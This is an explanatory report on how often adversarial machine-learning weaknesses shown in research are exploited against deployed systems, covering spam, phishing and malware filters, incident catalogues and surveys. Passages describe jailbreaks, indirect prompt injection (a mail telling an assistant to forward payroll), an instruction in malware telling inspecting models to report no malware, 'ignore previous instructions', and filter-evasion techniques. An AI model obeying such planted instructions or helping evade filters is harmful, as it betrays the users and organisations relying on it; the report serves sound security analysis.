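# How often adversarial vulnerabilities shown in the lab have been exploited in deployed AI systems

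## What adversarial vulnerabilities are and what counts as exploiting one

An adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone cause errors in a machine-learning system by choosing its inputs or training data. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could get altered messages past simple spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a way to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

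Few of those papers can show what happens to deployed systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences and found that only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems. We need other evidence to establish how often anyone outside research has exploited such a weakness in a deployed filter or chatbot.

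### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam. It works on numbers called features, such as how often the word "invoice" occurs in a message or how bright a certain pixel is. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total, called the score, with a threshold. A training procedure takes examples that people have already labelled and adjusts the weights until the scores mostly agree with the labels. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between the layers.

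A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a passage and appending it. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. A chatbot is a language model whose passage is the developer's instructions followed by the conversation so far. An agent is a language model that can also use tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages.

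### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means getting a harmful input past a trained model. For example, if a spam filter has learned to flag "free pills", a spammer can get a message through by writing "fr3e pi11s" instead. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model make a mistake. In research papers, the alteration is often too small for a person to see, but it doesn't have to be.

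Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. If a spam filter retrains on its users' reports, a spammer can open a thousand mailboxes, send the same advertisement to each and click "not spam" on every copy until the filter lets that advertisement through to everybody. A poisoner may also want to ruin the filter. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which the spam contains long runs of words from ordinary mail, so that a filter trained on it begins to block ordinary mail.

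A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write a fraudulent email posing as a bank, but produce the email when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a character reads one aloud.

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a language model reads while doing a task for someone else. For example, if a manager asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail and one message contains an instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address, an assistant with access to the file may do it. The manager is not the attacker here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is. Vassilev and colleagues say the weakness arises because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed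 into a web form runs as a database command.

Plenty of trouble involving AI falls outside these four. A thief who steals the password to the server on which a model runs has committed an ordinary break-in. A synthetic voice that talks a finance clerk into a transfer has fooled a person, and no machine-learning system erred. (The same synthetic media shown to a face-recognition system would count.)

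### Why computed attacks are strong

The spammer above was guessing. Someone who has the model can instead use its mathematics to compute which change to the input would most increase its error. Researchers call this a gradient-based attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the attack's strength using only the weighted sum.

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can shift each feature by 0.1 in either direction. Raising a feature with a positive weight adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, and so does lowering a feature with a negative weight. Each change is negligible, but an attacker who chooses the right direction for every feature can raise the score by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0.

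If every feature instead shifts by the same 0.1 but in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and the typical change in either direction is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. If a message sits 0.5 on the spam side of the threshold, the computed change is more than enough to move it across, while a random change would have to be about sixteen times its typical size.

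The gap widens with the number of features. If ε is the size of the shift, m the average size of a weight and n the number of features, the worst-case movement is ε × m × n. This grows in proportion to n, while the random movement grows only with √n. At 1,000 features the computed attack is about 32 times as strong as noise, and at a million, a modest number for a photograph, it is 1,000 times as strong. This is why a system can handle years of blurry and badly lit inputs and still fail on one computed to make it fail.

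Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the trick to work on them too. Their fast gradient sign method computes whether raising each input feature would increase the model's error, then shifts every feature by a fixed amount in the direction that increases it. They tested the method on a standard set of handwritten digits, shifting each pixel by 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they included such digits in its training, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise barely helped. The two versions they tried still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits altered by the method. Robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working correctly when someone is trying to make it fail, is evidently different from tolerance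 of noise.

It remains unsettled whether a large number of input dimensions is the root cause of adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) confirms by experiment that they get easier to construct as that number grows, but leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. For linear classifiers, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that an adversarial example exists if the input lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one. A spam message altered just enough to fall between the two boundaries is still spam, but the classifier no longer labels it as spam.

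### What the attacker can see

The calculation requires the sign of every weight. An attacker with a copy of the model can read the signs off, and most papers call this the "white-box" setting. Outsiders usually have to make do with sending inputs and looking at the answers, the "black-box" setting. (The labels are slippery. Apruzzese and colleagues found papers in which a "white-box" attacker knows the training data and others in which the attacker does not, and they advise dropping the terms. A threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, is safer.)

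An attacker can sometimes fool a model with only the ability to query it. One method is to submit many slightly different inputs and estimate from the outputs how to change an input to cause an error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent versions of this method typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, compute the attack on it, and try the result on the real target. In one of the digit-recognition experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial examples computed on one network fooled a second network 40.9% of the time.

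Querying a system helps an attacker only if it returns an answer, though, and many deployed systems give outsiders none. Apruzzese and colleagues call these systems "invisible" because the people they act on may not know whether anything happened, or why. Software that watches a company's network for intruders is an example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real intruder has no access to the detector's gradients, and that nobody designs such detectors for outsiders to query.

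An attacker also has to get past the rest of the system around the model. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, defines an AI system as an information system that has AI models among its components. Facebook's defence against spam, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The first looks for signs of automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using the kind of neural networks that papers often attack. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. Fooling a copy of the image classifier in a laboratory is therefore only weak evidence that the spam would get posted.

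A system can also err when its model is correct. In one attack that the same paper discusses, the attacker prepares a picture that turns into a different picture when the system rescales it. The model correctly labels the rescaled picture, but the attack still succeeds. This counts as an adversarial vulnerability because the system erred on an input that the attacker chose to cause the error.

### Five levels of evidence

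"Exploited" can mean anything from a suspicious line in a log to an injured customer, so it helps to fix a scale. Imagine an online marketplace that bans fireworks and runs the photograph in every listing through a classifier. A faint computed pattern, laid over the picture, makes fireworks pass for candles. Knowledge of this weakness could reach five levels:

1. **Shown on a research model.** A doctoral student trains a classifier on public photographs and finds the pattern.
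2. **Shown by researchers on a deployed product.** The student uploads patterned photographs to the marketplace from test accounts, watches the listings appear, takes them down and writes to the company.
3. **Attempted by a real adversary.** The marketplace's logs show a fireworks dealer uploading patterned photographs. The classifier catches every one.
4. **Succeeded.** Some of the dealer's listings go live.
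5. **Caused documented harm.** An accident report traces a burned hand to a rocket that the victim bought through one of them.

Level 3 differs from level 2 in who carries out the attack and why, but the attack itself may be the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a level 2 attack, in which researchers targeted a malware detector in actual use by changing just a few bytes in a file. This is much stronger evidence than a result on a model researchers built themselves, because it involves the whole system, but it is not evidence that a criminal has done the same.

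The scale grades what is publicly known. If the dealer's listings go live and nobody notices the pattern, the public record stays at level 2 even though the fireworks are being sold. A low level can therefore mean that nothing has happened or that nobody has looked. The scale is also finer than some in official use. It has three levels for use by a real adversary, while MITRE's *Updates* (2025), release notes for a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has one label.

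### The same weakness or the same method

Suppose the dealer has never heard of the student's paper, but blurs the photograph or stands the rockets in a candle box, and the listing goes through. The classifier has failed in the way the student demonstrated, by missing fireworks that a person would recognise at once, although the dealer computed nothing. Does this count as an adversary exploiting the vulnerability?

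A strict definition of exploitation counts a case only if the adversary used the method that researchers had shown, such as a gradient-based attack. A broad definition counts any case in which the adversary exploited the same weakness, by whatever means. Suppose an online marketplace's moderators collect 200 fireworks listings that got through screening with doctored photographs. In 185 of them, the dealer blurred, cropped or disguised the goods. Another 3 carry a pattern that researchers had published, and the other 12 contain odd speckling that nobody can explain. The broad count is 200, while the strict count is between 3 and 15, depending on how many of the speckled photographs were made with a method researchers had shown.

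The same uncertainty arises in real cases. Apruzzese and colleagues examined real phishing pages that a commercial detector could not classify with confidence. The tricks they found looked simple, but they wrote that they could not be certain no attacker had computed one without asking the attacker. A strict count therefore tends to be low both because exploits are rare and because proof is missing, and the count alone does not separate the two reasons. For intrusion detection, the count is currently zero. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade a detector.

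Without a limit, the broad reading would instead include too much, because it would count every mistake a classifier makes. An error counts only if the adversary shaped or selected the input, or the training data, in order to cause it. If a dealer posts an ordinary photograph and it happens to pass, the classifier is simply inaccurate, and Vassilev and colleagues also leave such errors outside the subject. But a dealer who tries ten ordinary photographs and keeps using the one that passes has exploited a weakness, because he selected that photograph for the error it causes.

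Which count to use depends on the decision. The strict count is better for deciding whether to pay for training against small computed changes, because that training addresses the published method and there is no reason to expect it to help with rockets in a candle box. For deciding whether the classifier can be left to screen the marketplace, the broad count is better, because customers can be burned whichever way the rockets get past it. The two counts are probably closer for language models, because a prompt that works in a paper is often plain text that anyone can paste.

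The record of each case should therefore include its level of evidence and whether the adversary used the researchers' method or only attacked the same target. In the marketplace case, for example, the computed pattern might never get past level 2, while blurred photographs take the weakness behind it to level 5.

Anyone who runs, buys or regulates a machine-learning system has to judge whether people exploit a demonstrated weakness and how much protection it deserves. That judgment requires cases of exploitation and a total to divide them by, so the next section covers the problem of finding both. Later sections cover the evidence by domain, starting with filters for spam, phishing and malware, followed by content moderation, face recognition and driving systems, and then language models and agents. The final sections compare the domains to examine why exploitation is common in some and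 absent in others, and then discuss what robustness work on advanced AI should put first.

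## Finding cases and turning them into a rate

An exploitation rate is the number of cases divided by a stated total, such as the number of web pages scanned or organisations surveyed. Both numbers are hard to find for machine-learning systems. Public catalogues list cases but give no total. Surveys supply a total, but respondents often cannot tell whether anyone has attacked their model. An assessor would probably start with the catalogues, because searching them takes an afternoon, then turn to the surveys, and then decide how much to conclude from finding little in either.

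### Incident catalogues

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures of every kind, submitted by journalists, users and researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. They got 6 results for "adversarial machine learning" and 2 for "evasion". Even if all eight were separate, genuine cases, they would make up only 0.5% of the reports.

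That figure is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. A keyword search finds only the reports that use researchers' vocabulary. The database's sixth incident is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and began posting abuse in 2016 after users bombarded it with abuse. This was poisoning, but a newspaper article about Tay need not contain either search term. The total also includes only failures that somebody thought worth writing up, so it misses routine ones, such as a disguised advertisement getting past a spam filter. The search also predates ChatGPT's release by a few months, so it doesn't cover attacks on modern chatbots.

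The database has grown since. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) extracted 1,130 incidents dated up to December 2024 and matched 320 of them to 47 AI companies. Most public incidents concerned content safety, such as a model producing harmful material, whereas academic papers and the companies' policies dealt mainly with technical weaknesses. An entry about harmful output is difficult to count without knowing what caused the output. For example, a chatbot that insulted a customer may have malfunctioned during an ordinary refund request, or the customer may have jailbroken it by spending an hour coaxing it into the insult.

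MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a narrower catalogue called ATLAS, which covers only attacks involving AI systems. The July 2026 edition contains 68 case studies, of which 18 are labelled "incident" and 50 "exercise" (MITRE, 2026). An exercise is usually an attack that researchers carried out as a demonstration.

Only about 8 of the 18 incidents involve someone causing a model to make errors or corrupting it. In most of the others, attackers used methods that would work against any software business. The most expensive incident involved Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads across many computers. Ray did not require a login, so attackers ran their own jobs on other people's machines for at least seven months without causing any model to make an error. The researchers who found the compromised machines valued them at nearly $1 billion.

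The count of 8 depends on a few judgement calls. In July 2025, for example, an intruder used a badly restricted access token to add code to Amazon's coding assistant. The code was meant to start an AI agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it from running. The count excludes this case because it looks more like tampering with software than fooling a model, since the agent would have received its instructions from the program that launched it. Including it would raise the count to 9.

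The 8 cases also reached different levels of evidence. Three of them support only level 3, an attempt by a real adversary:

- Phishing sites with doctored logos got past one model in a commercial detector, but other parts of the detector flagged them.
- A malware sample contained a written instruction telling any language model that inspected it to report no malware. The instruction failed on the models that researchers tried.
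- Criminals could buy a tool, ProKYC, for getting fake faces through identity checks. MITRE describes how a buyer could use it, without identifying a particular account that a buyer opened.

The attack succeeded in the other five, including Tay. In another, someone uploaded mutated copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share samples, and several companies began to classify the copies as ransomware although most would not run. In a third, a group got around the safeguards on Microsoft's AI service and let its users make sexual images of celebrities. The last two were frauds against face-recognition checks, with losses of $77 million and at least $3.4 million.

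None of the eight summaries mentions a gradient-based attack, so on this evidence the broad count is 8 and the strict count, which includes only computed attacks, is 0. The strict count depends on the method, and it would include the malware sample if the method were telling a language model to ignore its previous instructions, a trick that researchers had published.

Incidents make up 18 of the catalogue's 68 case studies, but that share depends mostly on who submits case studies, so it can't be read as the share of known attacks on AI that are real. If ten security companies each sent in one more demonstration, it would fall from 26% to 23% without any change in what attackers do. The catalogue's growth is misleading for the same reason. MITRE listed 33 case studies in September 2025, so the number doubled in ten months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham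 and Dotter, 2026) credits a joint project with banks, software companies and others for more than 20 new case studies, and describes a move to monthly releases. The first 33 entries include 10 incidents and the next 35 include 8, so demonstrations account for most of the growth.

ATLAS also rates each technique by the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. These ratings correspond roughly to level 1, level 2 and levels 3 to 5, respectively. Users can now filter the techniques by rating on the website.

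The filter helps in choosing what to read about, but counting the "Realized" techniques would not measure how often attackers fool models, because ATLAS breaks attacks into steps and many of the steps are ordinary. Among the first 30 techniques in the July 2026 data, which mostly concern research and preparation, MITRE rates 9 as Realized, 16 as Demonstrated and 5 as Feasible. The Realized techniques include acquiring consumer hardware and scanning a target's systems. The ratings can also lag behind the case studies. MITRE rates "physical countermeasures", which include disguises, as only Demonstrated, even though a man wearing a wig committed one of the two face-recognition frauds in the same catalogue.

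### Surveys of practitioners

A survey has a known denominator, the number of people asked. The best-known early one, by Kumar and others in 2020, covered 28 organisations. According to the summary by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, and they worried most about poisoning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds that most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure such systems.

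These findings are about readiness and do not give a rate of attack, but they affect how to interpret one. An incident responder who does not know how to secure a classifier is unlikely to recognise an attack on it, so that person's report of no attacks is weak evidence that none occurred.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023) comes closer to the question. This survey asked 139 practitioners about attacks that had occurred as well as attacks they feared, and it found evidence of real attacks on deployed systems. It found nothing about an organisation that predicted whether it would be exposed to threats. It did find that people's prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they perceived threats. Two companies that suffer the same attack may therefore give different answers because one of them employs somebody who has read about such attacks. (A later section takes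 up a larger survey, of 271 practitioners, in connection with why attackers use some weaknesses and leave others alone.)

The wording of the question matters at least as much. Kakkad and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which practitioners did not distinguish attacks on machine learning from ordinary security problems. Suppose 12 of 100 practitioners answer yes when asked whether anyone has attacked their machine-learning system. Follow-up calls show that 7 meant a stolen password or a flooded server, 3 had seen strange errors that nobody investigated, and 2 had found inputs that someone altered to fool the model. The 12% figure would be accurate for the question asked, but the rate for adversarial vulnerabilities would be between 2% and 5%.

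Survey respondents may also report attacks they have heard about rather than experienced. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, 8 of whom had worked with neural networks. Only one of the 8 had hands-on experience with generative adversarial networks, which produce synthetic data such as images, yet 4 identified security vulnerabilities in them. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security, but its association with a background in machine learning was not statistically significant. Twelve people are far too few to estimate a rate, but these results are a good reason to ask respondents for the date and details of an attack before counting it.

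Direct scans avoid some of these problems. Someone who checks a fixed collection of web pages, code repositories or job applications for hidden instructions knows how many items they checked and does not depend on anyone's memory. The section on hidden instructions reports several such scans.

### Missing cases and cases that should not count

A successful evasion leaves the victim very little to notice. A login with a stolen password may be logged as coming from an unfamiliar country, but a scam message that fools a filter is logged as harmless, along with millions of messages that really are. Even after someone finds the error, its origin may stay unclear, as with the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. They suggest that digital forensics might eventually help.

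Companies that notice an attack often keep the details to themselves. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) collected 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new cases. They say that published accounts leave out crucial information about the company and its AI application, which prevents a thorough study of what the attackers wanted. They found that many of the incidents arose because organisations had not followed established security and privacy practices, and they say that controlling access may help somewhat against direct attacks on AI. Similarly, more than half of the incidents in ATLAS had little to do with fooling a model. A collection of "AI security incidents" can therefore miss most real evasions and still overstate the number of adversarial attacks.

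Some evidence exists but is not public. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme, launched in September 2024, in which trusted contributors send MITRE reports of real incidents and receive anonymised reports from others. This may well be the best way to persuade a bank to disclose that someone fooled its fraud model, but the public catalogue does not show how many cases the contributors have exchanged.

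Companies' channels for reporting weaknesses also have gaps. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no such channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks at all. Of the policies that addressed AI, 80% put adversarial examples in scope, 71% prompt injection and only 27% jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak may therefore have nowhere to send it, and the company will have no record of it to count. An assessor could not answer their question even with a complete record, because these channels exist mainly for outside researchers who have found a flaw and so produce level 2 evidence.

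Other errors push the count up. One of the 18 incidents in ATLAS concerns Clearview AI, a company that makes a face-recognition tool for police forces. Researchers found that anyone could register an account on its private code repository. MITRE notes that an attacker with access to the training data could have made the deployed model misidentify people. But the people who got in were researchers, and the entry describes no misidentification. A count of exploitation should therefore exclude this case, even though ATLAS labels it an "incident".

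Security companies also have a commercial interest in what they publish. They carried out a little over half of the 50 exercises in ATLAS. Trend Micro announced one of its contributions in a text that also promoted its security platform, and called the contribution "both rare and highly impactful". The study was informative. Its researchers found more than 8,000 private stores of software packages exposed on the internet, with more than 1,000 AI models inside them. Outsiders could change the contents of about 70% of the stores. But the researchers found no attacker who had done so, and MITRE correctly filed the study as an exercise. A customer who reads only the announcement could easily think that a real attack had been discovered.

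Forecasts need the same care. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the market-research company Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Nothing in the catalogues suggests a share near that.

The errors in the two directions do not cancel out, because they apply to different cases. The missing cases are mostly quiet evasions of filters that have been in service for years, while the surplus ones are mostly demonstrations on new products, which attract attention because the products are new. A raw count is therefore likely to understate how much old weaknesses are exploited and overstate how much new ones are.

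### What an assessor can conclude from zero cases

An assessor will often find no cases. How much they can infer from this about the true rate depends on how many places they looked and how likely a case was to show up there.

Suppose the assessor picks 300 companies at random from those that use a certain kind of filter, reads one annual security report from each, and finds no exploitation. The true rate could still be above zero, because a random sample can miss rare cases. If a share p of companies suffered an attack, and every affected company reported it, the probability of finding none in 300 reports would be (1 − p)^300.

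At p = 1%, the chance of finding nothing is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be even lower. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, which can be estimated quickly by dividing 3 by the number of reports. The assessor can say with reasonable confidence that attackers exploit the filter at fewer than about 1 company in 100, but cannot say that nobody exploits it.

This assumes that every affected company notices the attack and reports it. If only a share d of them do, a random report reveals an attack with probability d × p, and the upper bound on p rises to about 3 ÷ (300 × d). If a tenth of cases get reported, the bound is 10%.

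| Share of cases that companies report | Upper bound after 300 reports with no cases | Reports with no cases needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 300 |
| Half | 2% | 600 |
| One in 10 | 10% | 3,000 |
| One in 100 | 99% | 30,000 |

The 300 clean reports in the last row are almost worthless as evidence, because we could get the same reports even if attackers had exploited nearly every company in the sample.

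The reporting share is usually a guess, but an assessor can sometimes measure it, for example by sending 20 known evasions past a company's filter without warning the staff who watch it, then counting how many appear in the next security report. If 2 do, the share is probably closer to a tenth than to a half. Real attacks may be harder to notice than the test ones, which would make this estimate too high.

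The calculation also requires a random sample of independent cases. The contents of the AI Incident Database depend on what journalists and volunteers choose to submit, so the formula doesn't apply to its 1,600 reports. Even a random sample may contain less information than its size suggests if the cases aren't independent. If all 300 companies buy their filters from the same three suppliers, the sample behaves more like 3 observations than 300, because a trick that beats one supplier's filter will probably work at about a hundred companies.

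To turn cases into a rate, the assessor has to choose a unit and use it for both the numerator and the denominator. A man in a wig filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California by using stolen identities to pass an automated identity check, and dozens of the claims succeeded. MITRE counts this as one incident. It would also be one in a count of attackers, but at least 180 in a count of attempts. A government agency that wants to know what fraction of its claims are fraudulent needs to divide the number of fraudulent claims by the total number of claims. A regulator comparing identity-check companies needs to know how many of those companies' checks attackers have beaten, out of the number of companies compared.

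### Comparison with ordinary software flaws

Security teams have a similar problem with ordinary software. They hear about far more flaws than they can fix at once, so they want to know which ones attackers use. A public numbering system, CVE, gives each published flaw an identifier, and the share of published flaws that attackers are known to have used is a base rate. Older estimates usually put it at a few per cent. Demonstrated weaknesses in AI might follow the same pattern, with attackers using only a few of the many that researchers find.

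The comparison with conventional software vulnerabilities is loose, mainly because the denominators count different things. A CVE identifier normally refers to a flaw in a particular product, which its maker can fix with an update. A paper on adversarial examples often describes a property shared by a whole class of models, and there may be no update that removes it. Dividing known attacks by the number of papers would produce a meaningless rate, because the thousands of papers on the subject do not each describe a separate flaw. The numerators also differ, because breaking into a server often leaves traces such as a new program or an unexpected connection, while an evasion may leave only a wrong score.

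Even in ordinary software, people disagree about what belongs in the denominator. The company that maintains Ray fixed four reported flaws but says the missing login is a design decision, because it intends Ray to run only on protected networks. Because the flaw's identifier is marked as disputed, some automated scans leave it out, although attackers have exploited the flaw for months.

The comparison with ordinary software flaws works better for products built around language models. Piao and colleagues describe a view that the result of a failure matters more than how it happens, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it passes through a database or a language model. Such a flaw can receive an identifier and an update like any other. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data without the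 recipient opening it. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft fixed it. According to MITRE, there is no evidence that any attacker used it, so it would count in the rate's denominator but not its numerator, as an unused flaw in a web browser would.

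## Spam, phishing and malware filters

People who send spam, phishing messages and malware routinely evade filters, and spammers were doing so before most research on adversarial examples existed. The incident catalogues omit most of these cases, so the better evidence comes from companies that run filters and from researchers who collected attackers' messages, web pages and programs.

### Innocent words in spam

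In a good word attack, a spammer adds innocent words to a message to get it past a spam filter. Suppose a filter adds up word weights and blocks any message that scores 2 or above, and the spammer's message scores 6. Innocent words such as "meeting" and "Thursday" each subtract 0.5. Adding eight of them lowers the score to 2, so the filter still blocks the message. A ninth lowers it to 1.5, and the message gets through with its advertisement unchanged.

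In a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that appears in 6 of every 1,000 spam messages and 10 of every 1,000 legitimate ones gets a weight of ln(0.6), or about −0.5. The filter treats each word as independent evidence, so enough words that are slightly more common in legitimate mail can outweigh the words that make a message an obvious advertisement for pills.

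In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek described adding words typical of legitimate email to spam as one of the most common techniques spammers used. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum-entropy filter's training sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate email.

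| How the spammer picks words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Does not work | Does not work | None |
| Common English words | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words much commoner in ordinary text than in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

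The figures for untested words are for a spammer who picked the most useful of four collections of English text. Adding random words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already done this that the filters had learned to associate random words with spam.

To test words, the spammer needs an account protected by the filter and a message that the filter only just blocks. The spammer adds one dictionary word at a time, sends the message to that account, and keeps each word that gets it through. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

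Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. Before retraining, the best word lists made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum-entropy filter 99.9% less. After they retrained the filters on examples of the attack, both blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But they drew the words from the same lists in training and in testing, so a spammer who found a new list could presumably have got more spam through until the next retraining.

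Spammers have kept adding harmless-looking content to mislead filters. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account by an anti-abuse researcher at Google, describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable web domains, which the filter would read but the recipient would not see.

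### Text in pictures and hidden passages

Spammers can also get around word weights with image spam, in which the message is a picture of text, so a text-only filter has almost nothing to score. Defenders can add software that recognises letters in pictures, but spammers can then distort the letters.

Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, measured how common such tricks are now by checking by hand 386 phishing emails from 2024 that people had reported to Signal Spam, a French organisation. In 181 of them, or 47%, the main message was in a picture. None of the pictures had distorted text, which may mean that plain pictures still work well enough. Another 59 emails, or 15%, used the good word attack that Lowd and Meek had tested some twenty years earlier. These emails contained hidden passages of innocent text copied from sources such as news articles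 and Wikipedia.

These are shares of reported phishing emails, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The share built to evade a filter is probably lower, because ordinary advertisers also put text in pictures and the study had no legitimate emails for comparison. The hidden passages are better evidence of intent, since a recipient can't see them.

It is harder to tell whether the tricks worked. Dalmiere and colleagues ran the emails through SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, and estimated each trick's association with the spam score while holding the others constant. Emails with text in pictures scored about 0.6 points lower than emails without it, and emails that used Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, scored about 1.9 points lower. Hidden innocent passages had no clear association with the score, and emails with badly formed web code scored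 about 2.2 points higher. But the filter's rules dated from 2025, so these scores don't show what any filter decided when the emails arrived.

### False reports to Gmail

Retraining a filter on labels from users gives attackers another way to manipulate it. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of their own messages to Gmail as "not spam", hoping to change what its filter classifies as spam. Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

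This is strong evidence that real adversaries attempt poisoning, because it comes from the company that runs the filter. But it supports only level 3. Bursztein does not say how much spam any of the four attempts let through, and four attempts on one filter in a few months are too few to estimate a rate for filters in general.

One defence is to limit how much each user can contribute to the training data. If a spammer controls 1,000 accounts and uses each to report 100 messages, the filter receives 100,000 false labels. If Google counted at most three reports per account, only 3,000 of those labels would count, and the spammer would need more than 33,000 accounts to get 100,000 counted. Spammers do buy accounts in bulk, and Bursztein attributes much of this trade to such limits. He also recommends comparing each new version of a filter with the previous one, and releasing it only if it correctly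 classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) reported that spammers had already tried various ways to poison learning filters. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, also published by Virus Bulletin in 2006, reviewed an experiment in which poisoning made a filter block more legitimate mail.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

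A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect passwords. Some detectors find the logo in an image of the page and check whether the web address belongs to the logo's owner. Apruzzese and colleagues studied how attackers evade one commercial detector, which combines several image classifiers.

The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Among those that imitated the 40 most targeted websites, it could not confidently classify 9,174 and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers searched these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after inspecting 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 were hard to classify only because they differed from the detector's training data, such as when a company had changed its logo.

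| Trick | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tricks. Six pages, for example, had neither a logo nor a company name.

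The target of 100 possible adversarial examples was set in advance, and analysts inspected 4,600 pages to reach it, a rate of about 2.2%. If the uninspected half was similar, the whole month contained about 200. This rate applies only to pages that the detector was unsure about. The detector would have confidently labelled a page that fooled it completely as harmless, and the analysts would never have seen it, so the sample leaves out the most successful evasions.

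None of the 100 pages looked like a gradient-based attack, but Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule one out. A blurred logo, for example, looks the same whether the phisher blurred it by eye or used a program to find the most effective blur. The researchers considered guessing far more likely, since it takes less effort and evidently works. The broad count is therefore up to 100, while the strict count is zero confirmed cases and an unknown number of undetected ones.

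In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) found similar tricks in a much larger collection. They tested seven detectors on real phishing sites from July 2021 to July 2023, using 451,514 sites for most of the tests. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the tidier collections in the original papers. Part of the drop had causes other than evasion, such as companies redesigning their logos. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that attackers had removed login forms, removed or recoloured logos, and in one case written "facebook" in capitals. Computed changes to logos also fooled several of the detectors, but the researchers made those changes themselves.

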